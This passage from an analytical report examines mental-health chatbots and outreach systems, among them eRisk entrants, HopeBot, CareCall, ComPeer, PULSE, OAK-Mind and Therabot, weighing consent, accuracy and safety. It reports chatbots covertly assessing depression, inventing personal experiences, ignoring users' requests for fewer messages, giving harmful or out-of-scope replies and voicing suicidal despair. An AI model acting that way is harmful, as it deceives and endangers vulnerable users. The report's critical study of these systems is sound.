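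HopeBot gives the whole PHQ-9, so it also asks everyone about thoughts of death and self-harm, which Gong and Guecha's interviewer avoids. Its response to worrying answers is weaker. The safeguards direct people to outside services but don't hand them over to a human, and neither version of the study reports how often keywords triggered the safeguards or what they missed. Keywords can easily miss someone who writes that everyone would be better off without them. Some participants also complained that when they disclosed intense feelings, HopeBot kept repeating that it wasn't a licensed psychologist.

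### Whether people are franker when they don't know

The competition's ban on direct questions is a research rule that deceives nobody, because the personas aren't people. But in a product, the same design would assess a person who believes they are only chatting. Among the entrants, Miyaguchi and colleagues suggest that such systems could cheaply flag people for follow-up by professionals, and Gong and Guecha mention clinical screening. Their 20 interviews cost about $2 per persona, so a company could afford to assess its users covertly.

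The best argument for assessing depression covertly is that people hide it when they know someone is looking for it. They may be ashamed, or worried about their job or what a clinician will do with the answer. A question about sleep or hobbies feels harmless, so they might answer it more honestly than an item on a depression questionnaire. If covert questions identified people who would otherwise deny their symptoms, some of them might get help sooner.

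eRisk can't test this argument, because its designers built the conclusion into the personas. The instructions that Marmol-Romero and colleagues gave their chatbot explain that the simulated user is "explicitly designed to avoid answering such direct questions" and may seem uncomfortable when asked about mental health. A chatbot that avoids the subject will naturally do better with such a persona. This says nothing about how often real people react that way.

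The same team compared three versions of its chatbot. One responded with empathy and shared a short "personal experience", another responded with empathy alone, and the third only asked questions. The two warmer versions put seven or eight of the 12 personas in the right severity band, and the question-only version got five. With so few personas, this is only slight evidence that warmth helps. It isn't evidence that secrecy helps, because all three versions hid their purpose. The "personal experience" was a further deception, because a chatbot has no such experiences.

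Most of the questions in these interviews aren't especially indirect. Gong and Guecha's interviewer can ask whether someone has been crying more often or feels guilty a lot, but it conceals that each answer adds to a depression score. An open chatbot could ask the same gentle questions after explaining their purpose.

HopeBot provides some evidence that assessing people openly doesn't necessarily stop them from talking about their feelings. Participants gave it 8.4 out of 10 for how comfortable they felt expressing their feelings without judgement, and their most common explanation was anonymity. But these were volunteers who had just completed the same questionnaire on a form. The study had no covert version for comparison, and participants may have understated their symptoms equally on the form and to the chatbot. A service that has flagged a user also can't honestly offer the same anonymity,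 because it already knows whose account it is writing to.

### The objection from consent

Someone who answers "How have you been sleeping?" in a friendly chat has not agreed to let a company calculate a depression score, store it or act on it. Because they don't know they are being assessed, they can't refuse, correct a mistake or choose to have that conversation with a doctor instead.

A person chatting with an app that presents itself as a companion has no warning that it may be assessing them for depression. This makes covert assessment different from the unannounced inferences doctors make, which a defender of the practice could cite. A good GP may start with small talk and watch how a patient responds, but the patient knows that they are talking to a doctor and why doctors ask about sleep.

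The prospect of franker answers is also a weak justification for assessing people covertly. If people hold back because they fear the consequences of an answer, hiding the assessment prevents them from taking those consequences into account but doesn't remove them.

Covert assessment also has an accuracy problem. People who know they are answering the PHQ-9 can think back over the past two weeks first. In small talk, "I'm always exhausted" may be a joke about having a toddler. Gong and Guecha's scorer could still treat it as constant fatigue, and the speaker would have no reason to correct it.

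The deception is also hard to keep up if the assessment is to lead to help. Once the system classifies someone as severely depressed, it has to mention depression to offer help, and the person may then realise what the earlier questions were for, just when their trust matters most. Someone who felt tricked might reject the offer, or be more guarded the next time anyone asked how they were, including a friend or a doctor.

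Even an open design can become more covert. HopeBot's participants signed a consent form before their 20 turns of general conversation. If a product started the same chat unannounced and revealed the questionnaire only at the end, the person might disclose a great deal before learning the chat's purpose.

### Two ways to open the conversation

Suppose a diary app flags a user called Sam after a week of bleak entries. A covert chatbot might write, "Hey Sam! How's your week going? Been up to anything fun?" If Sam replies that nothing has been much fun lately, the system records a possible loss of pleasure, and the chatbot asks about sleep next.

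An honest opening needs more words:

> "Hi Sam. I'm this app's automated assistant, not a person. Some of your recent entries sounded low, though I may have misread them. Would you like to answer nine standard questions about depression? One is about thoughts of death or self-harm. The app will save your answers, but no staff will read them. You can say no, or turn these messages off. If you might hurt yourself, here is a crisis line you can contact now, without waiting for me."

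The last part would need a working number for Sam's country, and the sentence about staff would have to be true. If a clinician reviews the answers or may contact someone, Sam should know that before starting.

This message gives Sam a reason for the contact and, like Koko's bot, an easy way to say the software is wrong. It also lets the chatbot ask about suicide without a sudden change of subject.

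The honest message is long, and it reveals the flag to anyone who can see the screen, so the phone's notification should show only that the app has sent a message. Some people will be alarmed to learn that software has been assessing their diary. The covert greeting avoids that reaction only while Sam doesn't know about the assessment. Sam would find the honest message much less of a shock if the app had asked permission to analyse entries at sign-up.

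Fewer people may reply to a chatbot that says it is assessing them for depression, and neither eRisk nor HopeBot can show how many fewer. Researchers could measure how disclosure affects candour without deceiving anyone about the study as a whole. They could recruit volunteers who agree that some of their chats over the coming month may include a hidden assessment, randomly assign them to open or covert questions, and have a clinician interview everyone. The volunteers would be a little more suspicious than ordinary users, but the interviews would show which approach was more accurate.

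## Chatbots that choose when to get in touch: CareCall, ComPeer and PULSE

In the HopeBot and eRisk studies, researchers decided when each conversation took place. A service that contacts people first has to choose the time itself, and a badly timed message can annoy or alarm the recipient. CareCall, from the Korean company Naver, phones people on a fixed schedule. ComPeer, a chatbot for students, plans its messages around what each student has told it. PULSE uses passive sensing to estimate when a cancer survivor might want support.

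None of the three systems is a chatbot that makes unrequested contact with people because they have been flagged as at risk of depression. CareCall and ComPeer are chatbots, but their users had agreed to hear from them, so the calls and messages are scheduled prompts even when the software picks the time. Officials chose CareCall's users because they were isolated, not because they were depressed. PULSE predicts people's moods but has no chatbot and has never contacted anyone.

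### Check-up calls to people who live alone

*CareCall* (2020) describes the original system, which rang contacts of COVID-19 patients in Korea and Japan twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and respiratory symptoms. The later version holds an open conversation and is meant to help prevent "lonely deaths", in which people who live alone die without anyone noticing. South Korea has passed a law to address this problem.

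*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) examines a pilot in Seoul in which CareCall rang 301 people between June and August 2022. Participants were in their 40s to 60s and lived alone, and 87% received a state benefit for people on very low incomes. Officials who already provided their social care recommended them for the pilot, and participants gave informed consent before enrolling. Most also continued to get check-up calls from humans.

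CareCall phones people once or twice a week and talks with them in a female voice for two or three minutes about daily life. A large language model writes each reply based on the conversation so far and 20 sample dialogues. After the call, other software rates the person's meals, sleep, general health, outings and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also checks for emergencies such as chest pain, dizziness or difficulty breathing. Social workers see the results on a dashboard and can play the recording.

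Mood isn't one of the five ratings, and the emergencies that Jo and colleagues list are all physical. If someone told CareCall that they saw no point in going on, it would probably go unnoticed unless a person listened to the recording.

Seoul hired 14 part-time social workers to monitor the calls. If they heard about skipped meals or poor sleep, they told their team and rang the person. They reported anything serious to the officials in charge of that person's care. The researchers interviewed five of the workers, who each looked after 20 to 28 people. Two three-minute calls a week to 28 people produce less than three hours of recordings, which is manageable for someone working 16 hours a week. But the 20,180 people flagged in the earlier PHQ-9 screening example would need about 940 such workers.

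### What the social workers heard

The social workers valued the open conversation because it told them more than a checklist would. One said she worried more about users who lay in bed all day and had depression than about those with jobs and friends. Two learned from the recordings that users had been in hospital, and contacted them to ask why and offer support. Another compared CareCall to a patrol that goes ahead and reports back.

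Some users looked forward to the calls, and a few said it was easier to talk to a machine. One explained that friends who rang might suggest dinner, which the user sometimes didn't want because of their depression but felt uncomfortable refusing. With CareCall, they didn't have to turn anyone down. This is an advantage for people who withdraw when they are low, though it could also make it easier for them to avoid friends.

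Users also expected help that CareCall couldn't give. Many were afraid of collapsing alone and wanted it to call an ambulance. The developers refused to offer this because they didn't trust the software to catch every emergency and didn't want to sign a contract promising that it would. Others asked for meal deliveries, a refrigerator repair or someone to go with them to the doctor. When one user said they were ill, couldn't afford a doctor and wanted to speak to a person who could help, CareCall replied, "Why don't you see a doctor?"

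In some districts, welfare officers monitored the calls and could sign a user up for free meals. Seoul's part-time workers lacked that authority and could only pass requests on. One described users desperate for someone to accompany them to the doctor, and said she felt bad that she couldn't help. A handover needs a person who can arrange help as well as listen.

CareCall's language model also gave some inappropriate replies. A developer reported that it had told someone, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family". The remark is rude, and it could be dangerous for a person who already believes their family would be better off without them. When another user said they felt unwell, CareCall answered "Congratulations!" The team had tried to prevent bad replies by choosing suitable sample dialogues and training the model to avoid certain phrases, but neither method could guarantee that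 every reply would be appropriate.

The developers also couldn't guarantee that CareCall would ask a particular question. Local governments wanted it to screen for dementia or check whether people had taken their medicine, but the developers could only make such questions more likely. A system like that can't reliably give the PHQ-9. HopeBot avoids this problem by using a fixed list of questions.

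The praise comes from a favourable sample, because people who disliked CareCall and stopped answering weren't included. The researchers observed focus groups with 14 users, none of whom had missed more than a week of calls, and interviewed five of them. They also didn't measure loneliness or depression before and after the pilot.

### What memory of past calls changed

The first version of CareCall saved nothing from one call to the next. It kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk, and telling people who were already seeing a doctor to see one. One user said that after they had mentioned a backache, the next call should have asked about it. The lack of memory did the most damage to the sense that someone was keeping track, which the calls were supposed to provide.

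Naver then gave CareCall a memory. After each call, a language model summarises what the person said about health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets, and CareCall reads the summary before its next call. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared 1,252 call logs from 66 people whose CareCall had a memory and 81 whose CareCall did not. They also interviewed nine users of the version with memory. By October 2022, around the end of the study, CareCall was calling about 6,000 people in South Korea.

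People gave more detail about their health when CareCall had a memory. They also disclosed more, and reacted more warmly, the more calls they had in which it referred back to earlier ones. But some lost interest when it kept asking about a chronic illness that would not change, and sensitive health topics raised privacy concerns. The versions with and without memory had different users, who were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference could come from who was in each group.

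A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025) compared healthcare chatbots with and without memory among 84 people and found that memory made them less willing to disclose private data, mainly because it seemed riskier. Both results may be right. CareCall's users were isolated people who got regular calls from a service their own officials had recommended, and the 2024 study looked at what they actually said. Someone who gets an unexpected message from an unfamiliar chatbot is probably more like Yang's participants.

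The way a chatbot refers to earlier conversations also affects how people see it. Jo and colleagues cite research by Cox and co-authors which found that people thought a chatbot was more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what they had said before, but worried more about privacy. When it referred to earlier conversations only vaguely, they doubted that it had understood them. Designers face the same choice when a chatbot follows up with someone who has said they feel hopeless, and either approach shows the person that the chatbot kept a record.

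One benefit of the fixed timetable was that it gave officials a reason to check on people who normally answered but had stopped. In most places that used CareCall, they contacted anyone who missed a certain number of calls in a row. In the outreach trial, by contrast, patients who never responded stopped getting messages.

### How ComPeer plans a message

ComPeer chooses when to message users instead of following a timetable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built it for university students on QQ, a Chinese messaging app, and gave it the character of a fellow student. GPT-4 performs most of its functions, in several separate roles.

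The event detector runs when the student has sent nothing for five minutes. It searches the conversation for mention of an illness, a bad feeling, a difficulty or a plan, and picks a time later that day to bring it up. In one example, a student says at 7 p.m. that he is nervous about the next day's presentation. ComPeer talks it through with him, then writes again at 10 p.m. to ask how the slides are going.

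At midnight, a second process reviews the previous day's conversations for anything that upset the student, difficulties they face and their plans for the next day. The schedule module uses these findings, along with the date, the weather and ComPeer's invented character, to draft a plan for the new day. It adds further events as the detector finds them.

The detector can't schedule anything beyond the same day, because GPT-4 often chose poor times when it had to plan further ahead. The midnight review covers only one day of conversation. So if a student says on Monday that they're terrified of Friday's exam and doesn't mention it again, ComPeer may have nothing planned for Friday.

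When a message is due, ComPeer decides partly at random whether to send it. A language model has already scored the importance of the event the message is about, from 0 to 1. The software draws a random number in the same range and sends the message if the score is higher, so an event scored 0.8 leads to a message 80% of the time. This makes messages about trivial events less frequent without ruling them out. It would be a bad rule for people at risk of suicide, because even a concern scored 0.9 would go unmentioned one time in ten.

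If the student hasn't answered the last message, ComPeer waits three hours before sending another. Finally, the message writer picks an approach, such as asking a question, offering reassurance or sharing something about its persona, and writes a short text in character.

That last approach is deceptive. ComPeer told students that it was having a delicious breakfast, or was on its way to karaoke with friends. Its team included these invented activities deliberately, on the theory that friends grow closer by confiding in each other. CareCall's developers, by contrast, had struggled to stop their chatbot from inviting lonely people to karaoke, which it could not attend. The students knew they were talking to software, so the deception is less serious than it would be in an unexpected message, but someone who is depressed and isolated might still come to rely on a chatbot that pretends to have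 a human life.

### More conversation, but no clear drop in stress

Liu and colleagues recruited 24 students aged 18 to 25 who had recently been under stress. For a week, half of them used ComPeer and half used a version that replied in the same way but never wrote first. Both groups had to chat at least once a day and fill in a questionnaire every evening.

| | ComPeer | User-started version |
|---|---|---|
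| Stress at the start (0 to 40) | 24.45 | 23.54 |
| Stress on day 7 | 19.75 | 17.17 |
| Average daily rating of relief (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| Conversations each student started | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| Further conversations after a message from ComPeer | 11.9 | none |

Stress fell in both groups, and it fell slightly more among students whose chatbot never wrote first (6.4 points against 4.7). With 12 people in each group, the difference wasn't significant and could easily be chance. There was no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from chatting. Stress could have fallen anyway, because exams end and people who volunteer in a stressful week often feel better in the next one.

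The evidence in ComPeer's favour comes from trends within the week. Its users' ratings of relief rose by about 0.12 points a day, while the other group's fell very slightly, and its users also came to value its advice more. But Liu and colleagues tested trends for 11 questions, and the groups clearly differed on three. One of the three asked whether the chatbot did its best to help users out of difficulties, and on that question ComPeer's ratings fell faster. One student said they had begun to take ComPeer's care for granted.

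ComPeer's messages led users to have almost twice as many conversations and to share more of their worries, feelings and good news. But users started fewer conversations themselves, so the messages partly replaced chats that students might have begun when they wanted to talk. The outreach trial showed that heavier use doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Liu and colleagues designed ComPeer for people under stress who had no diagnosis of a condition such as depression or an eating disorder. The consent form told participants that ComPeer was not a therapist, and the researchers contacted them every day. The listed recruitment criteria include recent stress and an interest in using the chatbot, but no questionnaire to find undiagnosed depression. ComPeer had no procedure for handing a student over to a human, though the researchers suggest that a future version could recommend professional help when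 someone seems seriously unwell. The study's results therefore can't support using ComPeer with people whom software has flagged as depressed.

### Messages at the wrong moment

An early version of ComPeer sent six to seven messages a day. The students who tested it found this exhausting, especially when a new message arrived before they had answered the last. The version in the study sent each student about 17 messages in the week, or two to three a day. Students rated these messages 5.2 out of 7 on average.

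Students still complained at that rate. One was busy with an experiment when ComPeer messaged him about its lunch. Another got a message at seven almost every morning about ComPeer's plans for the day, and called this boring and mechanical. Students chatted most in the afternoon and evening, so a simple rule against early messages would probably have helped more than a more complex schedule.

Students tended to prefer messages that asked about their own health or work to messages about ComPeer's invented life (5.6 against 4.95), although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet about 60% of the messages were about ComPeer. Three students felt more anxious when it described studying hard, and in the second week a student who disliked exercise found messages about its morning workouts stressful. Such messages might distress a depressed person who can't get out of bed much more.

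ComPeer's most worrying fault was that it did not adjust to what students said in their replies, although it did pause if they didn't reply. When students wrote that they were busy and wanted fewer messages, the software counted this as a reply and kept to its schedule, so ignoring it was a more effective way to reduce the messages than asking. It could also bring up the same worry twice, because it counted two conversations about one problem as two events.

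Both faults are easy to fix in principle. A request for fewer messages should change the schedule at once, and the service should confirm the change. A company might not want this if its aim is to bring users back to an app, which the same scheduler could also do.

### Deciding from a phone's data

ComPeer can only respond to what someone has told it, and people often share less when they feel worst. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) call this the "diary paradox", because a support system that relies on a diary receives no entries when the person is too low to write. They instead use movement, location, sleep and screen time, which a phone can record without any effort from its owner.

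PULSE assesses whether the person wants to change how they feel and whether they are available for support. When both are true, it treats the moment as a possible opportunity to offer support. The distinction is sensible because someone can be miserable but busy in a meeting, or free but content.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses eight software tools to examine each moment. It can retrieve a summary of the day, look closely at one kind of data, compare today with the person's usual pattern, or find similar past days. It can also look up the person's earlier survey answers and how other cancer survivors in similar situations felt. The tools do the arithmetic, and the model selects what to examine next. A prediction usually takes 6 to 12 steps and 30 to 90 seconds.

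In one real case, PULSE had conflicting evidence. A participant wrote that they had been to a close friend's funeral and were worried about their mother's health. By mid-morning they had used their phone for two minutes, far less than usual. The model treated this as a sign of withdrawal, though the funeral could also explain it. Other survivors who had written about grief often wanted help with their feelings, but this person had both wanted to change their mood and been available on only 6% of 39 earlier occasions. PULSE gave that history the most weight and predicted that they didn't want to change how they felt, which matched their survey answer.

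This was a success by the study's measure, and a service using PULSE would have left a grieving person alone. The person may have wanted that, but many people who go without treatment believe they should cope alone. A system that learns from past refusals could stop offering them help, even at times when they would accept it.

### How often PULSE is right

Wang and colleagues tested PULSE on records from an earlier study in which cancer survivors had answered three surveys a day for five weeks. The test used 4,112 completed surveys from 50 people, 90% of them women and 94% white. PULSE sent no messages, so the study can't show whether anyone would have welcomed one.

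The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of "yes" answers and the share of "no" answers that the software got right. Guessing scores 0.5. The comparison system read one fixed summary of the data instead of investigating.

| What the software could use | Wants to change their mood | Available for support |
|---|---|---|
| No current diary, fixed summary | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| No current diary, PULSE | 0.651 | 0.713 |
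| Current diary, fixed summary | 0.655 | 0.552 |
| Current diary, PULSE | 0.743 | 0.722 |

A fixed summary of the phone data was almost useless without a diary entry. PULSE did much better without a current entry, but it also had access to the person's earlier survey answers, which may explain some of its advantage. A service that has just flagged someone new to it would not have those answers.

In about 65% of the surveys, people did not want to change their mood. If PULSE makes errors equally often in both directions, about 61% of its predictions that someone wants to change their mood would be right when it has a diary entry, and only half when it doesn't. Both are better than messaging people at random, which would be right 35% of the time. But PULSE was designed for moments without a diary entry, when half of its messages would go to people who didn't want to change their mood.

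The availability score also makes the system look better than it is. When Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy for each person separately, using the version with the diary, the average for availability fell from 0.722 to 0.603. A likely reason is that some people nearly always say they are available and others rarely do, so software can score well across the whole group by learning which people tend to be available. Timing a message requires telling one person's good moments from their bad ones, which is harder.

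All 4,112 predictions were for moments when someone had filled in a survey, so PULSE remains untested on the moments the diary paradox concerns, when people don't respond. A person who is too low to answer may also have left their phone in another room, so the sensor data can be missing along with the diary entry.

### Inferring that someone is getting worse

PULSE looks for a good moment within a day. A service might instead message someone when there are signs that their mood has declined over weeks. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can detect such a decline from phone and wearable data.

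Their system starts with a person's answers to two questions about depression, which give a score from 0 to 6. It then compares two weeks of data from around that time with two weeks from at least 50 days later. Four copies of a language model each examine one kind of behaviour: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. A fifth combines their reports, and a sixth estimates how the person would now answer the two questions. The system then classifies the person as improved, stable or worsened.

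OAK-Mind classified depression correctly for 56% of 124 American students in one dataset and 52% of 40 in another. Always answering "stable" would have been right for 45% and 40%, so OAK-Mind classified about 14 more students correctly in the first group and five more in the second. For anxiety in the larger group, it did only three percentage points better than always answering "stable". For depression in that group, earlier methods that gave a language model the data in a single prompt did worse than always answering "stable".

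These results are modest, and they were obtained under favourable conditions. Ji and colleagues included only students with complete data for both fortnights, which left out anyone who stopped wearing the device or let their phone run out of battery. They also counted a one-point change as better or worse, though a change that small may have no clinical meaning.

Older methods have also worked poorly on new data. Wang and colleagues cite a test of 18 algorithms on four sets of phone and wearable data. Many did little better than chance at detecting depression when trained on one set and tested on another. OAK-Mind avoids part of this problem because it needs no training examples, but both of its tests involved college students.

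### From a few bad nights to a message

One student in the study scored 0 for depression at both the start and the end. In between, their sleep got worse, but they became more active and spent less time confined to one place. Ji and colleagues gave the data to a simplified version of OAK-Mind, in which one model examined all four kinds of behaviour together. It classified the student as "worsened" on the grounds that the improvements "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration". The full system, which kept the four reports separate for longer, correctly classified the student as "stable".

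Nobody wrote to this student. But suppose a university wellbeing app used the simplified version to choose whom to contact, and a scheduler like ComPeer's to do the writing. The verdict enters the schedule as an event: the student is sleeping badly and becoming depressed. That sounds serious, so it gets an importance score of 0.9 and will very probably lead to a message. The writer picks reassurance, and that evening the student reads:

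> "Hey, I've noticed things have been getting harder for you lately and you're not sleeping well. You don't have to go through it alone. Want to talk?"

The part about sleep is true and the rest is false, but the student can't tell from the message which part was measured. Someone who felt fine before reading it may wonder what the app has detected that they haven't noticed. They may also be learning for the first time that it tracks their sleep.

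If the student replies that they are fine, just tired, the event detector could record tiredness as a new health problem and plan another message. The midnight review would then cover a conversation about poor sleep and possible depression, much of which the app itself had introduced. The original mistake would look better supported, even though the app had followed its instructions at each step.

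A better message would report only what the phone measured and leave its meaning to the student:

> "This is an automated message. You allowed this app to look at your sleep, and your sleep has been less regular than it was in September. That can happen for lots of reasons. Is it bothering you? If not, you can reply NO and I won't bring it up again."

The wording lets the student correct the inference in one word, though it can't make the inference more accurate. The correction only helps if the software acts on it, which ComPeer's scheduler did not reliably do.

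### Whether good timing helps

Researchers have built many "just-in-time" interventions on the plausible idea that support works best at the right moment. A 2025 meta-analysis by von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr pooled studies of how these interventions affect mental health. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the average benefit was small, results varied widely between studies, and there were concerns about bias.

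Even a reliable benefit wouldn't prove that timing was responsible, because the attention or advice in the messages might have helped at any hour. To isolate timing, researchers would have to send the same messages equally often to two groups, one at moments the software chose and the other at random moments. ComPeer's study compared messages with no messages, and PULSE's study involved no messages. The trial of hospital patients described earlier comes closer, because it randomises whether each survey leads to a message.

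Timing help well is also difficult for software in easier settings. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked on smart glasses that offer everyday help, such as bus times when the wearer nears a stop. They found that existing language models often offered help when it wasn't needed and failed to offer it when it was. An unneeded message about depression may be harder to forget than an unneeded bus time.

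*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a chatbot's ability to store what someone said from its ability to use it at a suitable time, and notes that long-term studies of AI support for mental health are still scarce. In short studies that followed people up, earlier improvements had often shrunk or vanished. ComPeer's main comparison lasted a week, and in the second week some students were bored by the chatbot's repetition.

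CareCall's fixed timetable has much to recommend it, at least until a trial shows that software can pick better times to call. People know when the call is coming and can arrange to be alone. Because everyone on the list gets a call, it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with them. But someone whose mood collapses on a Wednesday may have to wait until the following Tuesday. A service could shorten that wait by giving people a number to ring or a button to press between calls, so that they can decide when to get in touch based on how they feel.

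## Therabot: a chatbot that prompted patients while clinicians watched

Therabot contacted people on a fixed timetable, as CareCall did, but to treat them. Researchers at Dartmouth College in the US built it to provide therapy by text, using a large language model. In a 2024 trial, it prompted adults with marked symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to talk once a day for four weeks. Few trials have tested a chatbot that both generates its own text and starts conversations with people who have clinical symptoms. However, participants had agreed to these scheduled prompts, and their symptoms were identified from questionnaires they had chosen to fill in.

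### Two versions that failed

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began the project in 2019. In a podcast interview, Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Jacobson said the team trained the first version on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. This was a reasonable choice because research had found that contact with peers, such as other cancer survivors, can improve mental health. But when the team told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it struggled to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

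A language model learns what kind of text tends to follow other text. On a forum, people often answer a despairing post by describing their own despair, which can comfort the reader by showing that someone else has been through the same thing. A chatbot hasn't been through anything, so if it imitates these replies, it offers only the hopelessness and could quickly make a depressed person worse.

The team trained the second version on thousands of psychotherapy training videos. It answered the same question with "Mm hmm", which can be a good response from a therapist in person but is useless in a text chat. By about the fifth exchange, its replies usually traced the user's problems to their parents. Clinicians were satisfied with roughly one reply in ten.

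The researchers then wrote their own training data. They read the manuals of treatments that had worked in trials, picked out techniques that suit text, invented patients and wrote both sides of each conversation. A colleague reviewed every dialogue before the team used it to train the model. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. About six months before ChatGPT's launch, the team judged that around 90% of the model's replies were what they wanted.

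The team spent the next two years working on risks. Early models would help anyone who wanted to lose weight, including someone who might have an eating disorder. The team also debated the ethics of suicide with the model to check that it wouldn't encourage someone to die. Whenever it answered badly, they added dialogues with a better answer.

### Who took part

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to Gratzer, the team screened 1,707 people. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, which got the app eight weeks later. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the trial as consisting of 106 people and mentions the other 104 later, which may be why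 some press coverage leaves them out.

The same announcement describes participants as "diagnosed" with their conditions, but the fuller copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the PHQ-9 and two similar questionnaires as the entry criteria. Some participants who scored above the cut-offs would probably not have received a diagnosis from a clinician. Many also had more than one problem. Of the 210 participants, 142 met the criteria for depression, 116 for anxiety and 89 for a high risk of an eating disorder, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The trial took place between March and August 2024, according to its registration, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*.

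According to its registration, the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. It therefore left out many of the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous, though staff found that some participants did have suicidal thoughts.

For four weeks, the Therabot group received a daily notification with a conversation prompt. Participants could answer it, ignore it or open the app at any other time, and many opened it at night when they couldn't sleep. The prompts then stopped, but participants kept the app for another four weeks.

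Heinz and colleagues report that 95% of the group used Therabot, averaging 260 messages and 24 days of use. They write in their summary that these figures cover four weeks, but the most frequent user was active on 60 days, so the figures must cover a longer period.

### How much depression fell

The table shows the average fall in each score since the start of the trial. The weight concerns scale runs from 0 to 100.

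| | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Weight concerns | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

All these differences between the groups were statistically significant. For depression, the gap was 3.50 points at four weeks and 3.71 at eight. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they varied between people, gives effect sizes of about 0.58 and 0.62. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The National Elf Service cites published effect sizes at four weeks of 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns, which may have been calculated differently.

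Dartmouth's headline figure of a 51% reduction in depression symptoms compares people only with their own earlier scores. The figure is for eight weeks, according to Dartmouth's graphic. The Therabot group had improved by 7.93 points by then, so it must have started at about 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its symptoms fell by 27% without a chatbot, and just over half of the advertised improvement would have happened anyway. Regression to the mean, as in the Weibo study, could explain much of the waiting-list group's improvement.

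The trial also can't show what the daily prompts contributed. Between weeks four and eight, with the prompts switched off, depression scores fell by another 1.80 points in the Therabot group and 1.59 in the waiting-list group. Therabot's advantage therefore appeared almost entirely during the weeks with prompts and lasted after they ended. The prompts may have produced this advantage by bringing people back each day, or the first month with any new therapy app may be the most useful. Researchers could test this by giving everyone Therabot and sending prompts to only half.

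### Compared with what?

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, argued in comments to Gratzer that almost any digital tool will beat a waiting list, because people expect to improve only when they are given something. In other studies, he said, a countdown timer, a mood tracker and the game Tetris had worked as well as various digital mental health tools. Participants in the Dartmouth trial knew whether they had Therabot and rated their own symptoms, so their expectations could easily have influenced the scores.

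In a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, Jacobson called the comparison "reasonable enough" because most people with mental health conditions get no treatment. That is a fair defence if the aim is to test whether Therabot is better than nothing, but people without a therapist can increasingly talk to other chatbots. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of people who reported a mental disorder had turned to a chatbot, so the realistic alternative to Therabot may often be ChatGPT.

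*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial in the Czech Republic that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily miss a modest difference between the two chatbots. Jacobson's team plans to compare Therabot with human therapists next.

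### Who read the messages, and how soon

During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read every message to and from Therabot, and other team members read them too. Participants had consented to this. Jacobson told Pushkin that he usually read a message within about an hour and didn't sleep much.

Accounts conflict on whether staff read Therabot's replies before or after participants did. The Star reports that a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. The National Elf Service, which draws on the full trial paper, says staff reviewed messages afterward. The second account is much more likely, because it fits the one-hour figure Jacobson gave and because the team had to contact people to correct replies they had already seen. The review could therefore limit the damage from a bad reply but couldn't stop participants from seeing it, and a whole conversation can go wrong in an hour.

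Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes Therabot's faster mechanism for emergencies, a classifier that checked conversations for signs of a crisis. When it detected a crisis, a button flashed on the screen that connected the person directly to 911, the 988 crisis line or a text service. A member of staff also called or texted to assess the person and arrange more care if necessary. Therabot kept talking even to people who refused further help or didn't pick up the phone. Jacobson reasoned that someone in danger should keep the one source of support they were willing to use. The classifier was sometimes wrong, for instance when people mentioned thoughts of death but had no intention of acting on them.

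Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. Many of the corrections seem to have involved medical advice. Several people described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it, and Therabot gave treatment advice instead of referring them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team contacted each person and recommended seeing a doctor.

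The team had spent two years looking for dangerous replies but hadn't anticipated this problem. A crisis classifier probably wouldn't catch it either, since a question about an infection isn't a crisis. The staff found these replies because they read ordinary conversations as well as flagged ones.

Staff made only 13 corrections. If Therabot answered each message once, it sent about 27,000 replies, so staff corrected roughly one in 2,000. The other replies weren't necessarily good. If one in ten had still fallen short of what the team wanted, as in the earlier evaluation, there would have been about 2,700 of them. Either the model had improved a great deal or staff contacted people only about the worst mistakes, or probably both.

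### Why the result belongs to the chatbot and the staff

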